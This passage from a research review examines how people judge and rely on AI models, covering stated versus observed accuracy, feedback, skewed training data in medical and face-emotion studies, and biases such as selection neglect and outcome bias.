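| Measure | Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a prediction is right | 0.27 | 0.45 |
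| Agreement fraction | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switch fraction | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Reported trust | 0.10 (possibly zero) | 0.77 |

The comparison slightly favours observed accuracy, which varied by 40 points while stated accuracy varied by 30, but that can't explain the large difference in the switch fraction. A high stated accuracy increased switching and reported trust only if the observed accuracy was also high. Confidence scores still had a clear effect on belief (0.56), but they did not change how often people followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. So people can come to see a model as more reliable without changing how much they rely on it, and an experiment that measures only one of these may miss an effect or exaggerate it.

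### Does it help to explain the percentage?

People may make little use of a stated accuracy because they don't understand what it means. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve loan applications. One group saw only the model's advice, and another also read that the model was 75% accurate. A third group read the same figure with a comparison, such as that the model was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

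Neither the accuracy percentage nor the comparisons changed how often people followed the model. The comparisons may have made decisions worse. Participants who saw them were correct in 48% of their final decisions, compared with 54% for those who saw only the advice and 55% for those who saw the plain percentage. The model was right on seven of the ten applications, so all three groups would have done better by always following it. A second experiment showed 248 people all three comparisons and found no difference in how much they relied on the model with each one. People who were more comfortable with numbers did not respond differently. Several participants said the percentage was clear enough without a comparison.

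This is consistent with the speed-dating results, where Yin and colleagues also found that a stated accuracy of 70% had no more effect than no figure. He and colleagues think participants probably overestimated their own skill at judging loans, so 75% did not impress them. That would fit the finding that people follow a model more after they learn their own score, but He and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy.

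A newer experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), shows a similar pattern. Participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing answers from an AI system with a stated accuracy of about 76%. If the system was about that accurate on these questions, participants would have done much better by simply accepting its answers. Adding explanations of the answers did not improve participants' accuracy further.

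Relying too little on a model is therefore as much a problem as relying on it too much. In these tasks, people would have made better decisions if they had found the accuracy figure more convincing, because the model was better than they were. But the same figure would do harm if it led a doctor to follow a model that was worse than the doctor for a particular patient.

### Judging a model without feedback

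Users often can't check a model's answers, at least not soon. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people in this situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

In their first experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of 20 dates that most people feel sure about. The researchers arranged the model's predictions so that it agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these dates, but was always right on 70% of them. Participants received no accuracy figure and no feedback. On ten further dates, where every group received the same advice, people whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answers more often than those whose model had agreed with them least (*d* = 0.49). They also thought their model was more accurate, though the models were equally accurate. They relied on it more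 even when its predictions were wrong.

In a second experiment, 466 people also saw the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates. This figure had a significant effect on how much they relied on the model, but agreement no longer did overall. In a third experiment, with 402 people, disagreements on dates that people felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model if it otherwise agreed with them on such dates. These disagreements made no significant difference if the agreements had come on dates people were unsure about.

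Agreement between a user and a model is a reasonable clue to the model's reliability if their errors are independent. It is misleading if they tend to make the same errors, and Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases. For example, if a user has learned to recognise a disease mainly from male patients, a model trained on men may seem reliable because it makes the same mistakes about women as the user does.

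The most recent evidence extends this to language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. The assistant was right on all of the first four questions for some students, on two for others, and on none for a third group. In the first experiment, all 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

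On a fifth question, the assistant persuaded students 95% of the time if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The students had noticed the errors. Those whose assistant had always been wrong rated it as often incorrect and gave it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for the one that had always been right, but most still took its advice. The researchers had deliberately chosen a fifth question that each student was unsure about, which probably made the students easier to persuade. On the fourth question, where students had started out confident, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them only 35% of the time.

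Without feedback, the students could not tell good assistants from bad ones. Across the whole series, Jones and colleagues report persuasion rates of 67% for helpful assistants and 21% for unhelpful ones when people learned the answers, but 38% and 48% when they did not. Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. This agrees with the older finding that observed accuracy has a strong effect, and adds that people may need someone to point out the errors. Jones and colleagues write that no earlier study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied either stated or observed accuracy. They varied only observed accuracy, so it is still unknown whether a published benchmark score makes people more likely to follow a language model.

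In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a model's assessments of 15 skin lesions without revealing which were correct. Each participant received one of five introductions to the model and one of five sets of lesions. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions in the introduction made little difference. Compared with an introduction without examples, a warning that blurring or rotating an image could change the model's result affected ratings of individual cases but did not reliably affect general trust in the system.

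Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The set of lesions a participant saw explained 31% of the variation in *calibration*, the distance between a person's trust and the model's actual performance, and the introduction added only 3%. But the model's performance differed between the sets, so this distance would vary between them even if every participant gave the same rating. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were much closer, at 6.4% and 5.4%. Participants' calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, as one would expect if nobody told them the answers.

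People may trust two models differently even when they observe the same accuracy in both. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a classifier that made one false alarm in 14 images. A comparison group saw no errors. Trust depended on how serious the mistake seemed and on whether it came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The order in which patients arrive during a hospital's trial of a model could therefore affect how much staff trust it.

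### How far the results carry over to medicine

Most of the participants in these experiments were paid online workers, and the rest were mainly students. They made decisions about strangers' dates, imaginary loans or quiz questions. Some experiments paid a bonus for correct answers, but a mistake cost participants only between about ten cents and a dollar. Yin and colleagues caution that their finding on stakes may not hold for doctors making life-or-death decisions. All of the speed-dating experiments lasted a single session, whereas a clinician may use a model for years. Participants were also poor at the task, with an average accuracy of 54% on the first 20 dates in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment. An expert with good reason to trust their own judgement might give a reported accuracy less weight.

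None of the speed-dating or loan experiments warned participants about the training data, which is their most important limit for the hospital's problem. Yin and colleagues' participants read that a model had scored 95% on speed daters, but were given no sign that those people differed from the ones they were about to judge. A user who knows that nearly all the patients in the training set were men has a specific reason to doubt the reported accuracy. An experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, which Yin and colleagues describe, is an early hint that people may give such a reason little weight. Participants chose between models for predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes. Their choices depended mostly on the stated accuracy, the source of the model and the size of the training set, and less often on whether the training data were relevant.

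## What do people conclude when they learn that the training data were unrepresentative?

Patients prefer a medical AI trained on representative data, but they seem to mind unrepresentative data no more than being told nothing about the data. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) found this in a survey of 3,000 US adults, reported in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The survey is the most direct evidence on how the public weighs training data against performance, but it doesn't show how people judge a model that performs well despite unrepresentative data.

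### Choosing a visit for a rash

Respondents imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a clinic where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. They read about two such visits at a time, chose the one they preferred, briefly explained why, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis, from 1 to 5. Each person did this for six pairs, and the survey collected 36,000 judgements of visits.

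Six features of the visits varied at random. The AI's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. Respondents learned that the training data were representative of the US population, that they were "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy", or nothing about them. The other four features were whether a clinician was present and whether the FDA (the US regulator of medical devices), the Mayo Clinic (a well-known US hospital group) and the local hospital had each approved the AI.

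Because the features varied independently, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one. Respondents had to choose one visit from every pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being picked. The published results imply that respondents picked about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. The difference, 18.4 percentage points, is the *average marginal component effect* of having a clinician present. This effect is the change in the probability of choosing a visit when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features.

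| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Effect on choice, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
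| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | 11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | 7.8 |
| Disproportionately white, male and wealthy data | No information about the data | No significant difference |

Performance clearly mattered most, but comparing its 32.5 points with the 11.9 for representative data exaggerates its lead. The 32.5 points are the gap between the best AI on offer and one that is worse than an ordinary family doctor. Going from an AI that matches a specialist to one that beats a specialist added only 7.7 points, less than representative data added. If the effects simply add up, respondents would on average favour a specialist-level AI with representative data (24.8 + 11.9 = 36.7) over a better-than-specialist AI with undisclosed data (32.5).

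The respondents' explanations also suggest that they noticed the information about the data. After their first choice, about 26% mentioned the AI's performance, 23% mentioned the clinician, and 13–14% mentioned data quality. Trust ratings followed much the same pattern as the choices.

### Why the skewed data made no difference

The study compared patients who were warned that an AI had learned mostly from wealthy white men with patients who were told nothing about its training data. The effect of such a warning depends on what people had assumed before they read it, so the comparison doesn't show that patients are indifferent to whose data the AI learned from.

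Suppose respondents thought that undisclosed data were equally likely to be representative or skewed. They should then have judged a model with undisclosed data about halfway between the other two cases, and learning that the data were skewed should have produced a loss of about 12 points, matching the gain from learning that they were representative. The survey would easily have detected a loss of that size. Bracic and colleagues used a very strict threshold for significance, so a loss of two or three points could have gone undetected, but even a three-point loss would mean that respondents put the chance that undisclosed data were representative at about one in five. On this reading, people already assume that undisclosed data are skewed, and the description "white, male, and wealthy" only confirms it. Their assumption would be reasonable, since Bracic and colleagues chose that description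 because it fits many data sets in current use.

The same result could arise if people give credit for openness. A clinic that admits to skewed data may look more honest than one that says nothing, which could offset some of the concern about the data. Comments in *In AI We Trust?* (2019), an experiment on AI-assisted decisions about people, fit both explanations. Many participants wanted to know how the developers had trained the AI, and one who received no description of the data found its absence "disconcerting". Respondents may also have taken "representative" as a mark of quality without seeing the skewed description as a problem. The survey did not ask what people assumed about undisclosed data, so it can't separate these explanations.

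An average can also hide differences in how people react. Researchers have found that diagnostic accuracy for skin conditions varies with skin tone, so a Black woman with a rash has more reason to worry about the data than a White man does. About 62% of the respondents were White. If they were indifferent to the skewed data and everyone else was 6 points less likely to choose such a visit, the overall effect would be only 2.3 points, which is below the threshold. Bracic and colleagues compared women with men and found no significant difference in how data quality affected their choices. That is surprising if women took the word "male" as a warning about their own diagnosis. But the description combined sex with race and wealth, so the result doesn't show how women would respond to a model trained almost entirely on men of all backgrounds.

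### The combination that matters most

As Bracic and colleagues acknowledge, an average marginal component effect averages over good and bad performance, so it cannot show whether a good result makes people disregard the nearly all-male training data in the hospital's case.

For example, representative data might have added about 12 points however well the AI performed, in which case a good result would leave people just as concerned about the training data. The average would also be 12 if representative data added 24 points when the AI was no better than a general practitioner and nothing when it matched or beat a specialist. In that case, a good result would remove people's concern entirely.

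The survey should contain the records needed to answer this question. It used three descriptions of the data and four levels of performance, so about one visit in twelve, or 3,000, would have combined skewed data with better-than-specialist performance, and about as many would have combined representative data with the same performance. Comparing how often respondents chose each kind of visit would be a fairly direct test.

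Even then, it would be unclear what "better than a specialist" meant, because respondents did not learn whether the AI had beaten specialists on patients like them or on another set of wealthy white men. Respondents who assumed it was patients like them would be right to give the training data little weight.

### The appeal of big data

Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2019), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, used the same kind of survey to study what people look for in algorithms that predict political events or whether offenders will commit new crimes. They found that several things that worry scholars matter little to the public. In their other experiments, people trusted algorithms considerably compared with other sources of advice, even when they knew very little about the algorithm or read that humans were just as good at the task.

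The size of a data set does seem to impress people. *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* (2019) describes four tests of whether people take words associated with "big data" as a sign of quality. Respondents consistently preferred algorithms that used more data when they knew nothing about accuracy and had no definitions of the technical terms. This preference has some basis, because more data often help a model, but size can't make up for a missing group. The kidney-injury model for US veterans learned from hundreds of thousands of records, and a patient who heard only that number might find it very reassuring.

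These descriptions told readers in words what the data were like, so readers did not have to discover anything. When researchers have shown people the training examples instead, many have failed to see a problem.

### Looking at skewed training images

In three online experiments reported in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) showed 769 people images from the training set of a prototype AI system that detects emotions from faces. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, the first experiment included a set in which the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. A model trained on these images could learn to infer emotion from race and classify a smiling Black person as sad.

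The second experiment examined a different problem, the absence of a group. Participants could see, for instance, only white faces among both the happy and the sad images. This is closer to the hospital's nearly all-male training set, because the images contain no false link between race and emotion but give the model nothing to learn from about Black faces. The third experiment compared five training sets:

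- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- only white faces
- only Black faces
- a mixture in which race and emotion were unrelated

In each experiment, the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most participants saw no bias in the training images. They generally perceived bias only if they also saw the system perform worse for some races, such as when it classified white faces correctly and Black faces incorrectly. Chen said that people who see such errors ignore the training data and judge the system by its results.

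White participants were a majority in the first two experiments, so the third recruited equal numbers of Black and white people. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Their greater sensitivity therefore seems to depend on a negative portrayal of their own group, and may not extend to a training set that leaves the group out. If so, women might not be much quicker than men to see a problem in an all-male training set, because it contains no negative portrayal of women.

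The researchers interpret the results as showing that participants didn't notice the pattern in the images. But the question was about how the system treated people, which the images alone don't show. Some participants might have noticed that every happy face was white without realising that this could affect the system's answers. Others might have realised it but waited for evidence of errors before calling the system biased. A separate question about who appeared in the images could distinguish these participants from those who missed the pattern.

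Perceived bias is also different from perceived reliability. A white user who correctly concludes that the system treats Black people worse may still expect it to be right about a white face. Another user might think that it treats everyone equally badly. The experiments show that people often fail to infer unequal treatment from skewed training images, but do not measure how often people expect the system to be right.

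### When errors are visible

An earlier experiment comes closer to measuring perceived reliability. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, told 430 people about a similar emotion reader, supposedly trained on nearly 10,000 faces that volunteers had labelled. Half the participants saw a sample of faces with correct labels, while the rest saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with happy faces labelled sad and vice versa. The flaw was in the labels rather than in who appeared in the data, but the experiment shows how concerns about training data interact with performance.

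Next, one group of participants saw the system classify two Black and two white faces correctly. A second group saw it classify both white faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly. A third group saw no results.

Participants generally noticed the inaccurate labels. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the accuracy of the accurate labels 6.1 on average and that of the inaccurate ones 1.8. They also considered the data much more credible when the labels were accurate. The table shows how this perceived credibility was related to *cognitive trust*, the belief that the system is competent and reliable, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

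| What participants saw of the system's performance | Trust if they found the data less credible | Trust if they found the data more credible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No results | 3.37 | 5.62 | 2.25 |
| All four faces correct | 4.61 | 5.75 | 1.14 |
| White faces correct, Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.66 | 0.13 |

Four correct answers cut the difference in trust roughly in half, mostly by raising trust among people who doubted the data. Bracic and colleagues didn't examine the combination of good performance and bad training data, and this result is the best available hint about it. It suggests that good performance partly makes up for bad data in people's minds. However, four examples are very weak evidence of accuracy, and participants saw the results themselves instead of reading an accuracy figure such as 90%. People may also overlook a missing group far more easily than a smiling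 face labeled "sad".

Once participants had seen the system fail on both Black faces, the credibility of the data made almost no difference to cognitive trust. Chen and Sundar attribute this to racial bias, and participants did rate that system as much more biased. But it also got half of its answers wrong, while the unbiased one made no mistakes. A comparison group that saw one error on a white face and one on a Black face would have separated the effect of the bias on trust from the effect of the errors.

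The effect of the errors depended on the kind of trust. Participants also rated how willing they were to take the system's advice, which Chen and Sundar call behavioural trust, although it measures intention rather than actual reliance. Accurate labels raised this willingness even among people who had seen the biased results. The increase was 1.39 points for those who had watched a volunteer do the labelling, compared with 2.32 among those who had seen no results. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have dismissed two errors as a one-off, and warn that credible data could lead people to rely too much on a faulty system.

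A favourable description of who is in the data can have a similar effect. Chen and Sundar tested this with 597 people (*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, 2024). Some saw the racial distribution of the training data or the backgrounds of the people who had labelled the data (Elon University, *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*). Signs of diversity in either led people to regard the system as representative, which was associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust.

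This agrees with the 11.9-point gain for representative data in the rash survey. In both cases, people responded to good news about the data before they knew whether the system worked equally well for everyone. That is a sensible first guess, but a model can still misread Black faces after developers add a few hundred of them to its training set. Chen and Sundar's 2023 paper cites earlier work by Chen in which people who expected a system to be fair trusted it more even after seeing biased results. Telling people, accurately, that the data are diverse may therefore delay the discovery that a model fails for some groups.

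By contrast, people do respond to plain figures showing unequal results. In *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021), participants read about a bank's "AI advisor". They were told that the balances of customers who used it grew by 20% a year, compared with 10% for other customers. They rated their trust in the advisor, saw separate figures for men and women, and then rated their trust again. Unequal results reduced trust even among people of the sex that benefited more. Self-interest alone would not explain this, since the advisor was still doing well for them. They may have objected to the unfairness, or suspected that a system with such uneven results had other faults.

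### Relying on a model for unfamiliar cases

All of these studies measured opinions, stated choices or intentions. The results are less reassuring for what people actually do when a model is used on cases unlike its training data.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied reliance under *covariate shift*, a form of distribution shift where the cases change but the relationship between their features and the outcome stays the same. One example is a hospital with more women than the training set, provided that a given set of test results means the same in both sexes. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, call it surprising that people in the study relied on the model more for the unfamiliar cases, where it performed worse. People may have done so because they were also less sure of their own answers on those cases. This would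 fit the persuasion experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students were much more likely to follow a bad assistant on questions they were unsure about.

A person who relies more on a model when it is less accurate will do worse than someone who relies on it equally in every case. Yet human judgement could add the most in unfamiliar cases. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) examined predictions of reoffending and of people's professions. According to Lai and colleagues, it suggests that a human and an AI together are more likely to outperform either alone on cases unlike the training data, because the AI is worse at them. To benefit, people have to recognise which cases those are.

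In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people can vary how much they adjust an AI's numerical predictions from case to case. The ideal adjustment was larger for cases unlike the training data than for familiar ones. Participants who saw both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar, and their final predictions were 143% to 176% further from the ideal than those of participants who saw only one kind. A nurse in the hospital, who sees men and women on the same day, may likewise settle on one general level of trust for all of them.

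A warning on each unfamiliar case reduced the distance from the ideal prediction by an average of 35%. A note on each familiar case saying that it resembled the training data reduced the distance by 28%, and using both messages reduced it by 49%. The messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. So people can use information about training data when someone tells them which predictions it affects.

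Similar messages affect decisions about health. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gave participants in an online study a score based on whether an input, such as an image or a sound recording, resembled the model's training data. When the score was low, participants trusted the prediction less and were less willing to act on it. Whether this improves care depends on the score's accuracy. The score may be low for a blurred photograph, for example, but stay high for a patient from a group on which the model performs badly.

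Lai and colleagues let people decide in advance when to use a model. Their 240 participants searched online comments for words, saw which comments the model labelled toxic, and chose the words for which they thought its labels could be trusted. Their choices made the model's toxic labels more precise. But when the model had been trained on comments from elsewhere, it still did no better than simply flagging every comment that contained certain words. Users can therefore find some of a model's strengths and weaknesses by watching it on their own data, but this doesn't necessarily make a poorly matched model worth using.

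Skewed training data can also make it harder to learn when to trust a model. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant used two models, one trained on balanced data and one on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers measured how often people followed the AI when only the AI was right, and how often they kept their own answer when only they were right. Participants were worse at this with the skewed model, while with the balanced one they improved over time. The skew also reinforced the common tendency to give too little weight to how rare a disease is. The sample was small, so these results need repeating, but they suggest that practice with a badly trained model may not teach users to correct for its faults.

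### Why the results differ

To conclude from a skewed training set that a model is less reliable for a certain patient, a person has to notice who is missing, realise that this could affect the predictions, and decide whether it affects that patient. The studies differed in which of these steps participants had to work out for themselves.

Chen, Jang and Sundar's participants had to notice the imbalance in a set of faces and work out its consequences themselves, and most saw no problem. The rash survey named the groups that dominated the data, so respondents only had to work out what this meant for their own diagnosis. The warnings that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested marked the affected cases, which left little to work out, and people made much better use of them. Visible errors and separate results for men and women show directly that the model works worse for some people, so no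 inference is needed. This may be why such evidence changed people's opinions so readily.

Two findings cited in Chen and Sundar's 2023 paper support this explanation. Anik and Bunt found that a demographic summary of the training data can help users identify biases. In another experiment, users who looked at labelled images couldn't tell a racially balanced set from an unbalanced one. A written summary such as "94% of the patients were men" is therefore likely to work better than a page of sample records, though the rash survey suggests that it may still have little effect on what people choose.

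The measured effect also depends on the comparison. Chen and Sundar's signs of diversity and the rash survey's representative data were both good news, and both had a positive effect. The skewed description was bad news that people may already have expected. The rash survey compared it with giving no description of the data. If the survey had compared it with representative data instead, the main finding would have been that skewed data reduce the chance of choosing a visit by roughly 12 points, even though respondents' choices would have been the same.

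## Why do people give the make-up of the training data little weight?

The two best-supported explanations are that people often don't think about who is missing from a data set, and that they treat a model's results as better evidence than a description of its training data. Overlooking the missing patients is an error, but relying on results is sound if the test included enough people like the patient. Psychologists and economists have found several other habits of judgement that could contribute, though mostly in experiments that didn't involve AI.

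### Generalising from an unusual case

Perhaps people know that a sample is unusual and generalise from it anyway. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett called this *insensitivity to sample bias* and tested it in 1980 with a vivid story about a woman on welfare. Changing Minds' *Biased sampling* explains that some readers learned she was typical of people on welfare, others learned she was atypical, and a control group learned neither. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the woman in the story abused the welfare system, and reading about her made attitudes to welfare less favourable whether or not readers thought she was typical.

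A hospital worker with this habit would know that nearly all the training patients were men and still expect the company's 90% to hold for women. The survey about rashes by Bracic and colleagues only partly fits this pattern. Describing skewed data to respondents made no detectable difference, but they preferred representative data, so they cared to some extent whether a sample was typical.

It is also unclear how mistaken the readers of the welfare story were. Even an unusual case shows that people can abuse the system, which might reasonably lead someone to view it a little less favourably. A vivid story is very different from a line in a model's documentation, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on a large sample.

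### The missing patients don't come to mind

*Selection neglect* means treating the data one has seen as if nothing had been left out. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) measured it with a number game. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had passed a quiz on it.

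In one round, participants saw 150, followed by 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. A control group of 38 people received the same information, except that they saw a 70 in place of each hidden number. Their median answer was 110. The median was 120 among the 74 people who had to work out the hidden numbers themselves.

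Across three versions of the game, 60% of the participants were best described as either correcting fully for the hidden numbers or ignoring them completely, so that middle figure does not describe most of them. The arithmetic does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because a short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. Neglect increased when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that people often never thought of the hidden numbers. Feedback on six earlier rounds did not reduce the neglect.

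If users of AI think in the same way, hospital staff who read that a model is "90% accurate" will not wonder which patients the developers left out of the training data, but a reminder should help many of them consider this. In experiments by Chen, Jang and Sundar, most people likewise saw no bias in a training set that contained only white faces. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that warnings on unfamiliar cases improved people's predictions, which fits the idea that a reminder would help.

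The rash survey seems to contradict this explanation. If respondents had never thought about undisclosed data, they should have preferred a clinic that disclosed nothing to one that admitted its data were skewed. However, each respondent read about 12 visits, many of which included a description of the data. These descriptions may have worked like Enke's reminder, leading respondents to notice when one was missing, whereas a patient in a real clinic would have no such prompt.

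People do sometimes notice gaps in data without being prompted. In *Censor Detection*, participants saw a small, possibly biased sample and drew what they thought the whole population looked like. They filled in missing data when the observations were sparse or conflicted with the shape they expected. A nurse who sees a table of training patients by sex probably expects about half to be women, and might be struck by a figure of 6%. Nothing in a single accuracy figure would conflict with that expectation.

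Noticing the gap in the training data would not be enough to correct for it, either. Enke's participants could work out that a hidden number was 70 on average, but staff who remember that women were missing from the data still don't know whether the model is right for 90% of women or 70%. The sensible response is to be less certain and ask for a test.

### Judging the data by the result

People may also infer from a good score that the training data were good enough. This resembles *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it turned out well, even when one knows everything the decision-maker knew.

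Baron and Hershey (1988) reported the classic experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided on a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

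In a later experiment, 40 people judged simple gambles that they were told depended on a fair roulette wheel. One man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They already knew the odds, so they could not have learned anything more about the quality of his choice from the result.

Each student in the medical experiment had rated both versions of the same case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by giving each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The effect was larger, with Cohen's *d* between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among participants who thought outcomes should not count, *d* was still 0.64. This is the only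 replication listed in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, part of an online atlas of replications.

By analogy, people who hear that a model scored well will probably think better of the decision to train it on men's records, and may expect it to work for women too. This would not always be a bias, because, as Baron and Hershey point out, an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Hospital staff are usually in that position. For all they know, the developers chose men's records because they had checked that the disease looks the same in both sexes.

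A test score is also much better evidence about a model than one patient's survival is about a physician's judgement. To show outcome bias, an experiment would have to tell people how accurate the model is for women and find that a higher overall score still raised their expectations for women. None of the experiments on AI has done this. In the study by Chen and Sundar, four correct answers raised trust among people who doubted the training data, but those people may simply have been learning from evidence.

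### Figures that are hard to judge alone

Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago showed in 1998 that people can prefer the worse of two options if they see only one at a time. In one of his examples, a dinnerware set had 24 intact pieces, and a larger set had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller one more favourably, but people who saw both preferred the larger one. Hsee attributed this to *evaluability*, meaning that when people judge something on its own, features that are easy to assess count for more than features that are important. Broken pieces are easy to recognise as a flaw, but few people know whether 24 pieces is a lot.

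A training set that is 94% male raises the same difficulty, because most patients don't know whether that is unusual or how much harm it could do. But "better than a specialist" is easy to understand, which may be one reason performance had the largest effect in the rash survey. A bare percentage may be harder to judge, since He and colleagues found that telling people a loan model was 75% accurate did not change how often they followed it.

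If evaluability were the main explanation, people should pay much more attention to the training data when they can compare two models. The evidence for this is mixed. Respondents in the rash survey compared two visits at a time and favoured representative data. But Kennedy and colleagues' participants, who chose between models, still paid relatively little attention to whether the training data were relevant. Comparison alone does not seem to be enough to make people give the training data much weight. It may still matter in practice, because a patient normally encounters one model in one clinic and, on Hsee's account, would give the training data even less weight than the survey respondents did.

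### Size as a sign of quality

A large data set may reassure people so much that they don't ask who is in it. In *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, 661 US adults compared pairs of algorithms that a judge might use in sentencing. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 defendants, and the algorithms used between 2 and 137 facts about each one. The number of defendants and the number of facts affected people's choices more than where the data came from, whether the code was public or whether a human had a role. When participants ranked the features directly, more than 200 put the size of the training set first, the most for any feature.

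The number of facts a model uses can be a poor guide to its quality. The researchers cite Dressel and Farid, who found that an algorithm using two facts predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses 137.

Another test suggests that the preference for big data is not very strong. Participants had 15 seconds to learn about an algorithm by clicking on boxes that each revealed one of its features. The 231 people who completed the task mostly opened the boxes at random or in the order they appeared, although they kept the one about the size of the training set open longest. They seem to value size when they see it, but they don't particularly look for it.

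The size of a training set matters even for a group that makes up a small share of it. If 6% of the 703,782 patients used to train the kidney-injury model for veterans were women, the training set had about 42,000 women, while a balanced set of 10,000 patients would have 5,000. By the coverage standard, the larger set could be better for women, though the women in it might still differ from those the model will be used on.

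This explanation also can't explain the results of the rash survey, which did not mention the size of the training set. And since the sentencing experiment gave no accuracy figures, it is unclear how much size would matter to someone who had already seen a good score.

### The belief that machines are neutral

Sundar, who helped run the experiments with skewed sets of faces, has a different explanation. Penn State quotes him as saying that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't". Someone who thinks only people are prejudiced may see no reason to ask whose faces a machine learned from. *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* cites earlier experiments in which people relied on an algorithm's advice on logic problems despite knowing it had made an error.

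A belief that the system is neutral would explain why most participants saw no bias in the images until the system made more mistakes with some races than others. Black participants were more likely to notice a problem, perhaps because they had less faith in the system's neutrality. But participants who had overlooked the pattern in the images would have given the same answers. To test Sundar's explanation, researchers would have to measure people's belief in neutrality separately, or compare their judgements of a machine with their judgements of a person.

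The belief also doesn't address the problem in the hospital's case. A model trained on men can fail for women without being prejudiced, because it may have too little information about them. A patient could be right that the machine isn't prejudiced against women and still be wrong to expect it to work as well for them. People who want an AI to have representative data, as many respondents in the rash survey did, presumably have some sense of this.

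### When the result is the better evidence

People may also ignore the training data for a good reason. They are right to do so after a sound test on the hospital's own female patients, but not if the 90% figure comes from the same nearly all-male records as the training set. They would behave the same way in both cases and could give the same reason.

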